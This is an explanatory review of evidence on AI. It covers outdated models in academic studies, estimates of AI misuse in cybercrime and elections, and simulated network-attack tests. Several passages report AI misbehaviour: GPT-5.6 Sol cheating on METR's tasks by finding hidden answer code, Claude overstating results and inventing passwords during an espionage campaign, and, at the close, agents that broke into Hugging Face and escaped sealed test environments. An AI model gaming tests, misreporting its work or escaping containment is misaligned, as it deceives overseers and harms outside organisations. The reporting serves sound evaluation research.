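Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of academic work, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 about language models. They found 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task in a field such as medicine, law, coding or education and reported a numerical result. An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and recorded what each paper tested.

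They then placed the tested models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and calculated a gap for each paper:

gap = ECI of the best model available at the time of testing − ECI of the best model the paper tested

Counting only the best model in each paper makes the gaps smaller, since many papers test several models. Gringras and Salahshoor could score 12,668 papers this way. The median gap was 10.45 points, and the middle half of the papers had gaps between 1.12 and 16.72 points. About 17% of the papers had tested the best model available.

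The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models in the papers improved about two thirds as fast. (The paper's abstract has higher figures, 10.85 and 5.53, apparently from an earlier run of the analysis.) The median gap fell from 12.63 points for papers published in 2023 to 2.21 for 2024, then rose to 14.01 from 2025 on. The dip was probably because GPT-4 had become the usual model to test and companies had not yet released anything much better. Then the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, pushed the frontier up.

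The median gap of ten points equals about ten months of progress at the frontier's average pace. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142.0 on the index, and its Claude Opus 4.5, from that November, scores 149.9. The median gap is 1.3 times the difference between them. It looks smaller on Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The median gap there is 94 points on the site's rating scale, which means that voters would prefer the best available model to the tested one about 63% of the time.

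These figures measure the gap on the day of the test, but the gap is wider by the time people read the study. When Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that researchers had tested their models on the day of publication, the median gap was 14.84 points. That is roughly how far the models in a new article trail the best AI its first readers could use. For someone who reads the article a year later, the gap is about a dozen points wider.

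### General claims drawn from single models

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than about the model tested. The odds of an abstract doing this rose by 23% a year.

The 52.5% is corrected for labeling errors by DeepSeek's model, which flagged only about 42% of abstracts as making general claims. Measured against labels from two human coders, the model caught about 75.5% of the general claims and wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the other abstracts. If p is the true share, the model should flag 0.755p + 0.045(1 − p) of the abstracts. Setting this equal to 0.42 gives a p of about 53%, close to the published estimate, which comes from a more detailed version of the same correction. The human labels are also somewhat uncertain. One coder's labels would have given an estimate of 50.2%, and the other's 58.6%.

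A general claim about AI may be right, and researchers have some basis for making one if they test ten leading models and all of them fail. They have very little basis if they test one cheap model, but the audit counts both cases the same way.

### Older models, cheaper models and unreported settings

Even a new model can do badly on a test if the tester leaves its reasoning mode off, gives it no tools or writes a poor prompt. This problem is called the elicitation gap. Gringras and Salahshoor call the wider shortfall in the academic literature the "publication elicitation gap" and divide it into three parts.

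GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but it was still the second most common model, after GPT-4o, in papers published in 2025 and early 2026.

The second is the choice of a cheaper or weaker model when the same company already offered a better one. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers in which the company had released a stronger model within 90 days of the tested one, and put the median difference at 12.63 points. This number has to be positive, because they counted only papers where a stronger model existed. It also depends heavily on one pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which accounts for 2,588 of the papers and whose dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's date for GPT-4, which is one day earlier, would put the pair outside the window and reduce the median to 8.54.

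Papers also often don't report the settings they used. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, Gringras and Salahshoor found that 2.2% mentioned in the abstract whether it was on. Of the full texts they could get, 21.2% mentioned it. Only 1.2% of the full texts reported every setting that applied. Readers can't check unreported settings, though these weren't necessarily poor.

Small losses from several of these causes can combine into a large one. Suppose nine things about a test are each slightly worse than they could be, and each preserves 95% of the model's performance. If the losses are independent, the model keeps 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its performance. If each preserves 90%, it keeps 0.90⁹, or 39%.

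Gringras and Salahshoor also try this with a real benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, on which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the programming tasks. They downgrade the model and its settings in nine steps, which brings the score down to 9.9%. Only three of the steps use results measured on that benchmark, and all three also involve switching to an older model. The other six are estimates from the nearest published comparisons, so the 9.9% figure is only illustrative.

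Multiplying the factors is a simplification that can overstate or understate the total loss, because the effect of one setting often depends on another. Suppose a model scores 100 with both a reasoning mode and a search tool. If it needs the reasoning mode to search well, it might score 60 whichever one is removed and still 60 with both removed, whereas multiplying gives 36. If each can make up for the lack of the other, the model might score 95 whichever one is removed but 60 with both removed, whereas multiplying gives about 90.

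### Missing dates and unnamed models

To calculate a gap, Gringras and Salahshoor needed to know when researchers had run their tests, but only 18.4% of 4,757 full texts gave a date. For nearly all the others, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The next table shows how their results change with this assumption. A longer assumed delay makes the gap smaller, because the best model available on the earlier date was weaker.

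| Assumed delay from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days (main analysis) | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The 180-day figure is roughly the usual time between an article's submission and its publication. Researchers finish their tests before they submit, so for journal articles the delay between testing and publication is probably longer than 180 days, and the gap smaller than estimated. For preprints, which authors post online without waiting for review, the delay is probably shorter and the gap larger. The main analysis therefore probably exaggerates the difference between the median gaps for journals (12.63 points) and arXiv preprints (2.91 points).

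In the 746 scored papers that state a test date, the median gap is 3.52 points, about a third of the main result. These papers may be unusual. Medical papers are much more likely to give a date than coding papers, and researchers careful enough to record one may also choose better models. Alternatively, the 180-day rule may assume test dates that are too late for the other papers. Applying the rule to the same 746 papers would separate these explanations. Their median would stay near 3.5 if the papers are unusual and rise towards 10 if the assumed dates are too late.

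A vague model name causes a similar problem. In 1,897 of the scored papers, the best model tested was called "ChatGPT" with no version. Gringras and Salahshoor treated it as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest plausible choice. They found a specific OpenAI model in the full text of 189 of these papers. Their assumption had made the gap too large in 119 of them and was harmless in the other 70. Leaving out every paper that mentions plain "ChatGPT" lowers the overall median to 7.49 points. Assuming that researchers always used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time lowers it to 2.21, but that assumption is too generous, because in many of the papers that specify a model, it was an old one.

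The median gap is therefore positive under every assumption they tried, but it could be anywhere from about 2 to 15 points. They changed only one assumption at a time, and combining a long delay with a generous reading of "ChatGPT" might shrink the gap further. The evidence that the gap is growing is stronger, because it grows under every assumed delay and when they replace the ECI with either of two other scales.

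Some of the audit's other weaknesses matter less than they appear to. The human coders agreed too rarely about which model was a paper's main one. The audit's registered rules required work to stop until this was fixed, but the authors continued and later chose the main model by a mechanical rule. However, the median only ranges from 10.45 to 14.01 if the strongest or weakest model in each paper's list is used instead. The search also missed about 40% of the relevant papers in two large topic areas, but the models tested in a sample of the missing papers were, if anything, slightly older.

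*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) supports the trend without relying on test dates. It measures the time from a model's release to the publication of a study that tested it. Across 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical literature, the average rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. Randomised trials, usually the most trusted kind of medical evidence, had some of the longest delays, with a median of 21 months compared with three months for preprints.

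Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame researchers' choice of models rather than the length of trials, because 62% of the trials tested a family of models that its developer had stopped updating, and the remaining trials were no further behind than other studies. But these data can't distinguish a slow trial from a poor choice of model. GPT-3.5 was a sensible choice for a trial that began in early 2023, but if the trial took two years, it would count as a study of a discontinued family. The comparison also includes only 22 trials of models still in development, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that it can't rule out some effect of slow research.

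### Whether negative findings lag more

Gringras and Salahshoor found no overall tendency for papers with negative conclusions about AI to test older models than papers with positive ones, a pattern that would have biased the literature against AI. The gap between the tested models and the frontier was 0.29 points smaller in negative papers than in positive ones, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. Some subgroups did differ, with negative papers testing models further behind the frontier in journals but closer to it in preprints.

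Even an equal lag can mislead readers in one direction. If an old model passed a medical exam, a new one very probably would too, but an old model's failure is weak evidence that a new one would fail. Readers who take both kinds of result as current will therefore tend to underestimate AI. How much depends on the task, and the audit can't show that, because its authors measured "distance from the frontier, not distance from truth". To find out whether an old result still holds, someone has to run the test again.

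### Studies rerun with newer models

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies published in the year to July 2026. In 35 of them, at least one tested model already had a successor when the study appeared, but only three had clearly repeated any tests with a newer model. Iacono picked the studies by hand and did the work alone in two days with an AI model's help, so these numbers don't represent the whole field.

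One of the most detailed reruns measured how often models write code that calls for software packages that don't exist. This is a security risk because an attacker can publish malware under the invented name. The original study, by Spracklen and colleagues, tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models were invented, as were 21.7% of those named by open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, and their rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%.

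The old result for commercial models had therefore largely held for about two years, although models had improved greatly on most benchmarks. The result for open models had not held, since the only one in the rerun, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.8% of names. But Churilov did not always use the best models available. For OpenAI, he tested GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning set to the minimum to save money, and he ran Anthropic's models without extended reasoning. His rerun therefore has some of the weaknesses that Gringras and Salahshoor describe, and stronger settings might have produced lower rates. He also checked names more strictly than in earlier versions of the study, which removed false alarms and cut his rates by about a fifth. Some of the same false alarms may have inflated the older figures, in which case commercial models have improved even less than the comparison suggests.

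*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could apply rules with chains of exceptions. Several results for frontier models did not replicate six weeks later with the same prompts and software. *CARE-MH* (2026) reran published tests of AI for mental health and found large changes on several measures when it had to use newer or substitute models. In one set of tests, it kept the answers the same and replaced only the AI model that graded them, and nearly all the scores shifted. A different score on a rerun can therefore come from a new grader or a more capable model.

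These few reruns don't justify discounting old results in general. Iacono suggests that rankings and claims about what AI can't do go out of date fastest, while findings about people, such as whether students trust a chatbot, probably last longer. That seems sensible, but he hasn't tested it.

### The reporting checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test AI models. Three items cover the exact model version, how researchers got access to it, and when they tested it. Three more cover why they chose that model over stronger or weaker models in the same family, whether they mean to describe the best AI available or a particular product, and what they compared it with. Five cover the settings, which are reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, surrounding software and prompts. The last two cover the number of runs with their sampling settings,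 and whether the conclusion matches the evidence.

They want journals to reject a paper without review if it leaves out the model version, the kind of AI it claims to describe or, where relevant, the reasoning mode. They estimate that stating all three takes about two sentences. However, the separate document that contains the full checklist has a different rule, which requires only the version and the test date. They acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two. There is a strong case for making the date compulsory, because much of the uncertainty in their own audit comes from papers that left it out.

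A checklist won't achieve much unless journals enforce it. CONSORT-AI, a guideline for clinical trials of AI, already requires authors to state the version, yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model also gave its version. Iacono recommends that authors also add a note when a journal accepts their article, listing the models released since their tests, and rerun a small set of cases chosen in advance if their main claim might have changed. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) did something similar, testing six models in August 2026, adding five newer ones in September and reporting the two sets separately.

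Better reporting would show readers how old the evidence is, but researchers would still need money to test newer models. Gringras and Salahshoor say a frontier model with its reasoning turned up can cost 10 to 100 times as much per unit of text as a smaller or non-reasoning model from the same company, so they also want research funders to cover these costs. For their own audit, they had planned to use GPT-5.4-mini to read the papers but switched to DeepSeek's model, partly because it cost about 7% as much.

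## Estimates of how often AI is misused

Gringras and Salahshoor could list the models that academics had tested because academics publish their work. People who misuse AI hide what they do, so any estimate of how often it happens starts from the cases that someone happened to notice. To calculate a share or a rate from those cases, an estimator also needs a denominator, such as the total number of conversations or attacks, and published estimates often have a poor one or none.

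### Who can see misuse

An AI company can read what people type into its own services. If someone asks for a fake letter from a bank, the company can refuse and ban the account. It usually can't see whether anybody sent such a letter, or whether the user was a fraudster or someone preparing a course on fraud. It also can't see how people use open-weight models on their own computers. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers cannot monitor or recall a model once people have downloaded it. If a company bans a fraudster who then switches to a downloaded model, the company's count of misuse falls while the amount of fraud stays the same.

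Security firms and the police start from the results of a crime, such as stolen data, locked computers and fake invoices, and seldom see the tool that the criminal used. A fraudulent email written by an AI model looks much like one written by a fluent human. There are exceptions, such as the experimental malware mentioned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which contacts an AI service while it runs and so gives investigators something to find.

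Outside experts generally see neither the conversations nor the break-ins. They supply probabilities instead, as the biosecurity panels did for epidemics.

These sources can't easily be combined, because the AI company has a record of the conversation, the victim knows about the damage, and usually nobody can match the two. Rising counts of attacks don't settle how often AI is misused either, since better detection also raises the count. Bengio and colleagues quote an industry figure that identity-based attacks, in which criminals typically log in as somebody else, rose by 32% in the first half of 2025. If security firms had detected 25% of such attacks before and 33% afterwards, the recorded number would have risen by 32% with no increase in actual attacks.

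Bengio and colleagues judge that AI very likely contributed to the growth of deepfakes and of phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). AI can easily produce both, and several sources report that attackers use it. They think AI has contributed much less to the growth in stolen data and passwords. These judgements seem reasonable, but nobody can turn them into a number of attacks because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, incident and threat reports "rarely allow for confident attribution".

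### Counting rare misuse

An AI company has the best view of its own service, but even it will struggle to count rare misuse. As an invented example, suppose ten out of a million conversations with a model are attempts at serious misuse. The company's automatic filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
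| Bad conversations | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless conversations | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations involve misuse, so a company that published its number of flags as a count of misuse would overstate the true number about a hundredfold.

Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms if they can tell from the text what the user wanted. But if they read 10,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random, they would have only about a 1% chance of finding the bad conversation that the filter missed. The company therefore learns much less about its misses than about its false alarms.

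The company could also try to correct the count for the filter's error rates, as Gringras and Salahshoor did for their abstracts. With the right rates, this gives ten bad conversations in a million. But if the company thinks the false-alarm rate is 0.1% and it is really 0.11%, the filter flags 1,109 conversations and the correction gives 121 bad ones, about twelve times the true number. If the rate is really 0.09%, the correction gives a negative number. The correction worked for the abstracts because about half of them made general claims. Serious misuse is so rare that even a tiny error in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate by more than the true count.

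A small share can still mean a lot of misuse. Bengio and colleagues say that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If those people averaged one conversation a week, the invented rates would produce 7,000 bad conversations and 700,000 false alarms each week. Those 7,000 conversations could come from 7,000 people or from a few dozen, so a count of conversations doesn't show how many people are misusing AI.

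### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

The best-known estimate of criminal AI use was based on recorded ransomware attacks, in which malicious software locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that 80.83% of these attacks came from groups that used AI. The working paper came from a research group at MIT Sloan, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells AI-based software for managing cyber risk.

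The 80% figure is mostly a result of how the researchers counted attacks. They listed groups that they believed had used AI, counted every recorded attack by those groups and divided by the total number of attacks. If one member of a group had once asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all of the group's attacks would count. By the same rule, practically all ransomware comes from groups that use search engines. The summary then reports the share of attacks by AI-using groups as "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

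The 80.83% is 2,272 attacks out of 2,811, but that total seems to cover only ten groups' attacks in 2024, not all recorded ransomware. A table in the paper lists attacks by ten groups, and their 2024 figures add up to exactly 2,811. Eight of the groups account for the 2,272, and Play and Medusa account for the rest. The security firm Cyberint counted about 5,400 published ransomware attacks in 2024, which would put the eight groups' share at about 42%, although trackers count differently. The table's heading describes all ten groups as AI-associated, and on that basis their share of the 2,811 would be 100%.

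The data also appear to contain errors. The table lists 117 attacks in 2023 by a group called RansomHub, but the paper cites an American government advisory that dates the group's beginning to February 2024.

The figure still spread, and in September 2025 Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told readers of a trade site that it was "based on comprehensive, real-world data". At the end of October security researchers began to criticize the paper. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), and said he monitored many of the groups and knew the claim to be untrue. He also objected that the paper described Emotet, which had been defunct for years, as AI-driven. Marcus Hutchins, who is known for stopping the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak, said he had laughed at the title and harder at the method. The paper gives WannaCry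 as an example of an AI-powered attack.

Gooding (2025), in *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware*, pointed out that Siegel and his colleagues had supplied neither a dataset nor a definition of "AI-enabled", and that the government advisories they cited didn't mention AI. MIT Sloan took the paper down and said it was updating it. Church's article on the school's site, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, now has a note saying that the editors removed references to the paper. Siegel told reporters that the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". That position is sensible, but it implies that the paper hadn't measured how much ransomware uses AI.

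The critics showed that the estimate had no support, but they didn't show what the true share is. Beaumont has written that he has never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and investigators like him can often tell how attackers got in, commonly with stolen passwords. This is good evidence against AI running most of the attacks, but much weaker evidence about whether the attackers use AI to write their emails or code. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic knew because the work had passed through its service, but an investigator at one of the victims might not have known.

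Gooding compares the claim with two annual incident surveys, one by the European Union's cybersecurity agency and one by the telecoms company Verizon. Both described AI-written phishing, but neither found evidence that AI was running ransomware attacks on anything like this scale. She also describes a survey, sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% of 1,100 security leaders named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. People can easily mistake this measure of worry for a measure of how often such attacks happen.

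### AI fakes in the 2024 elections

The World Economic Forum also measured worry before the 2024 elections, which took place in more than 60 countries. For its *Global Risks Report 2024*, it asked about 1,500 experts and leaders which risks were most likely to cause a global crisis that year. Of these, 53% chose AI-generated misinformation, which ranked second to extreme weather. Less than two weeks after the report came out, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which a fake of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

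The later counts were low. That December, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said AI content had made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found 27 pieces of AI-generated content that had gone viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed cases from around the world that WIRED magazine had compiled, and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some Venezuelan journalists, for example, had used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that people could have made most of the deceptive items cheaply without AI.

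Fact-checkers' counts of AI fakes leave out those that nobody detected, as critics often point out. Fact-checkers mostly see public posts, so they miss private messages, and they are more likely to notice a cloned voice than an article written by an AI model. If they were only a tenth as likely to catch an AI fake as any other falsehood, a measured share of 1% would correspond to a true share of about 9%, which is much larger but still a small part of the total.

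Fact-checkers also probably didn't miss the most dangerous material, because a fake that millions of people see is likely to reach someone who recognises it. Small, targeted fakes are easier to miss, but it would take very many of them to cause a global crisis. The counts are therefore strong evidence against the fear as the Forum's respondents expressed it, but weak evidence about how many voters read AI-written propaganda without knowing it. They also leave out false claims that real material is AI-generated, such as Donald Trump's claim in August 2024 that a genuine photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris was an AI fake.

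AI companies' own figures sounded much bigger. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the election. Many of those requests were probably jokes, and the company had no way of knowing how many people then made the picture with another tool. The number is therefore weak evidence of either a huge threat or a successful safeguard.

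### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reported in November 2025 that a group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had got into a few of them. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a handful of decision points in each operation.

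Anthropic had the operators' instructions, Claude's responses and the results returned by Claude's tools, and could tell that the operators had claimed to be doing legitimate security testing. An investigator at one of the 30 targeted organisations would at best have seen unusually fast activity from an unknown source.

Even so, the company's view had limits. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so a log in which Claude claims a successful theft doesn't prove that one happened. Anthropic said it had confirmed a small number of break-ins, which is stronger evidence than the logs alone. It also first announced that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

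Outsiders could check hardly any of this. Anthropic didn't name the victims, explain why it blamed China, or publish the technical traces that other firms could have used to search their own networks. China denied involvement. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the claims were bold and that Anthropic hadn't supplied verifiable evidence. Secrecy can be justified, since victims expect confidentiality and details may help other attackers. But readers still have to take the word of a company that has an interest in how people see its model's power and its own vigilance. Bengio and colleagues are careful to attribute the 80–90% figure to the developer that reported it.

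The figure is also hard to interpret. If it is the share of human working hours that AI replaced, the same team could run five times as many operations at 80% and ten times as many at 90%. If it is the share of separate steps that AI carried out, it is a poor measure of labour saved, because conventional software already carries out thousands of routine steps on its own. One campaign, however well documented, also doesn't show what share of espionage uses AI without a total to compare it with. It was the first such campaign reported, but earlier ones may have gone unreported.

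In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported a real-world attack that was autonomous from start to finish. That July the security firm Sysdig said it had found one, a database extortion operation it named JadePuffer. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026), an AI agent planned and carried out the operation with no human at the keyboard, and diagnosed a failed login in 31 seconds. The agent never saved the encryption key, so nobody could have unlocked the data.

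Others in the security industry doubted the description within days. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes a colleague at the firm Expel who thought that a person, apparently an unskilled one, was still directing the model. Both firms may be right about the facts and disagree about the word "fully". If a person chooses to attack and leaves the rest to an agent, whether that counts as an autonomous attack depends on a definition that few reports state. JadePuffer also suggests that autonomy and competence should be judged separately, since victims have little reason to pay criminals who can't return their data.

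### Risk models built from judgement

Some researchers who want numbers have stopped waiting for better counts and ask people to supply what is missing. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each model estimates yearly damage from four quantities:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

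They first estimate each quantity for attackers who use little or no AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then ask how each would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of cyber skill.

Suppose fifty groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The total damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 20%, attempts per group by 25%, the success rate by 20% (to 6%) and the damage per success by 10%, the total nearly doubles to $19.8 million.

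For one of the nine models, Murray and colleagues got the changes from a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities, and more about the effects of stronger AI than about those of weaker AI. To produce estimates on a larger scale, Murray and colleagues had language models play experts with various backgrounds. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

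The language models' probabilities were close to the human experts', but they often estimated that AI would change the quantities less, and they predicted less total damage. Their estimates were also more confident. When Murray and colleagues combined the estimates, seven of the nine models showed more expected damage with the AI of the time than without it.

The uncertainty in such a product grows quickly. Suppose an expert's 90% range for each of the four quantities runs from a third of the central estimate to three times it. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for the total runs from a ninth of its central estimate to nine times it. (On a logarithmic scale, the squares of independent errors add, so the range for four quantities is twice as wide as for one, and 3² is 9.) If the same mistaken idea of attackers distorts all four quantities in the same direction, the total could be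 off by a factor of 3⁴, or 81.

Overconfidence can also lower estimates of expected damage, because expected damage is an average and rare disasters pull it up. If the logarithm of the total follows a bell curve with the range just described, the average is about 2.4 times the middle estimate. Suppose another estimator had the same middle values but thought each quantity could be off by a factor of only two. Their average would be 1.4 times the middle estimate, which is roughly 40% less expected damage. The language models' narrow ranges may therefore explain part of their lower totals.

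Their agreement with the human experts on probabilities is weak evidence that either group is right. Language models learn from much the same reports that experts read, and one model playing ten experts isn't ten independent sources. It might even have learned the withdrawn ransomware figure. (Google's AI search assistant, at least, told people that the figure was "not supported by current data", according to TechRadar.)

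Estimates of AI misuse also depend heavily on assumptions about the attackers. Zhang argues that assessors often leave these assumptions unstated or don't base them on evidence. He proposes that they specify six things in advance, including the attackers' technical skill, money and time. If forecasters don't specify whether they mean teenagers or a foreign intelligence service, nobody can later judge whether their forecast of damage came true.

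No one seems to have compared the output of a model like this with later losses. The comparison would be difficult because records of losses are incomplete and because it would require estimating what the losses would have been without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. They publish the figures to help experts see where their disagreements lie, which is a fair reason, although experts can agree and still be wrong. Active Site's trial tested a different set of expert judgements about misuse and found that the median forecast for novices with AI was five times too high.

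However, researchers can check parts of a model. In a 2024 experiment, Murray's co-author Fred Heiding and his colleagues sent different kinds of phishing email to 101 volunteers. About 54% of recipients clicked the link in messages written entirely by AI, the same share as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. For that step, at least, estimators no longer have to guess whether AI can match a skilled person. The experiment didn't measure how many criminals will send such emails, which is the kind of quantity the nine experts disagreed about most.

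## Cyber tests in simulated networks and behaviour on real systems

Fred Heiding's experiment showed that AI can write phishing emails as well as a human expert, but a phishing email is only the start of a break-in. To test whether an AI model can carry out the rest, testers have it attack a simulated company network. The result is only a remote estimate of what the model would do in deployment, because real networks have defenders and most real users never ask for an attack. In 2026 some models got into real systems during testing, which let people check earlier test results against behaviour on real systems.

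### The 32-step network

AISI, the British institute that helped to test Kimi K3, built a simulated network called The Last Ones. The model has to steal protected data from an imaginary company in 32 steps, which include finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and moving from one computer to the next. AISI estimates that a human would take 20 hours to complete all the steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups them into nine milestones, so that testers can score partial progress.

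In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the seven attempts it didn't finish, Mythos Preview averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's overall average.

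In May AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts, up from the earlier version's 3 of 10, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise could easily be luck. If its two versions were equally good, chance would split their nine successes at least this unevenly 37% of the time. Results on a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates a site with industrial control systems, are better evidence of improvement. The earlier version never finished it, and the later one finished 3 of 10 attempts. AISI pointed out that the earlier version had got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking control systems.

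The simulation is easier than a real attack in several ways. The model starts with access to the network, and the testers tell it to attack. The network has no defenders and lacks common security tools, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. The designers also know that a route through the network exists, which a real attacker wouldn't know. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

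To illustrate how much a defender might matter, suppose one has a 5% chance at each step of noticing the attacker and shutting it out. Only 19% of attacks (0.95³²) would get through all 32 steps unnoticed, so a model that finishes 60% of its attempts in an undefended network would finish about 12% in a defended one. But a criminal who attacked ten defended networks would still have about a 70% chance of taking over at least one.

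### How quickly the tasks got longer

AISI also estimates time horizons using a set of shorter hacking tasks. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. For example, it estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% time horizon at 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI didn't know whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

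The February estimate didn't depend much on the choice of models, since leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. It is much less certain how far the two new models are above the trend, because the tasks had become too easy for them. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so these tests don't establish where it would begin to fail.

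It did so even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit keeps results comparable over time but also makes models look weaker than they are. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks every time within the limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. On the simulated networks, AISI sets the limit at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

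### Three answers from one test

Testers can get very different results from the same attempts, even when they agree on the tasks and the limits. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that June and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model found hidden code that described the expected answer.

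The next table shows METR's three estimates. The last column uses an invented example in which a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails two.

| How cheating is scored | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Success rate in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 20% |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 50% |
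| As success | over 270 hours | | 80% |

Counting cheating as failure can make the estimate too low, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for a skill that the task wasn't meant to measure. Excluding it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It also thinks the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats, so another tester might get different results from the same tasks.

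METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This judgement is sensible, but it is a remote estimate, even though METR had just tested the model itself. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, OpenAI also rated the model below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement but treated it as "High" in cybersecurity.

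### What the incidents add

That summer OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had then got into outside organisations' systems. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says the developers hadn't intended these actions.

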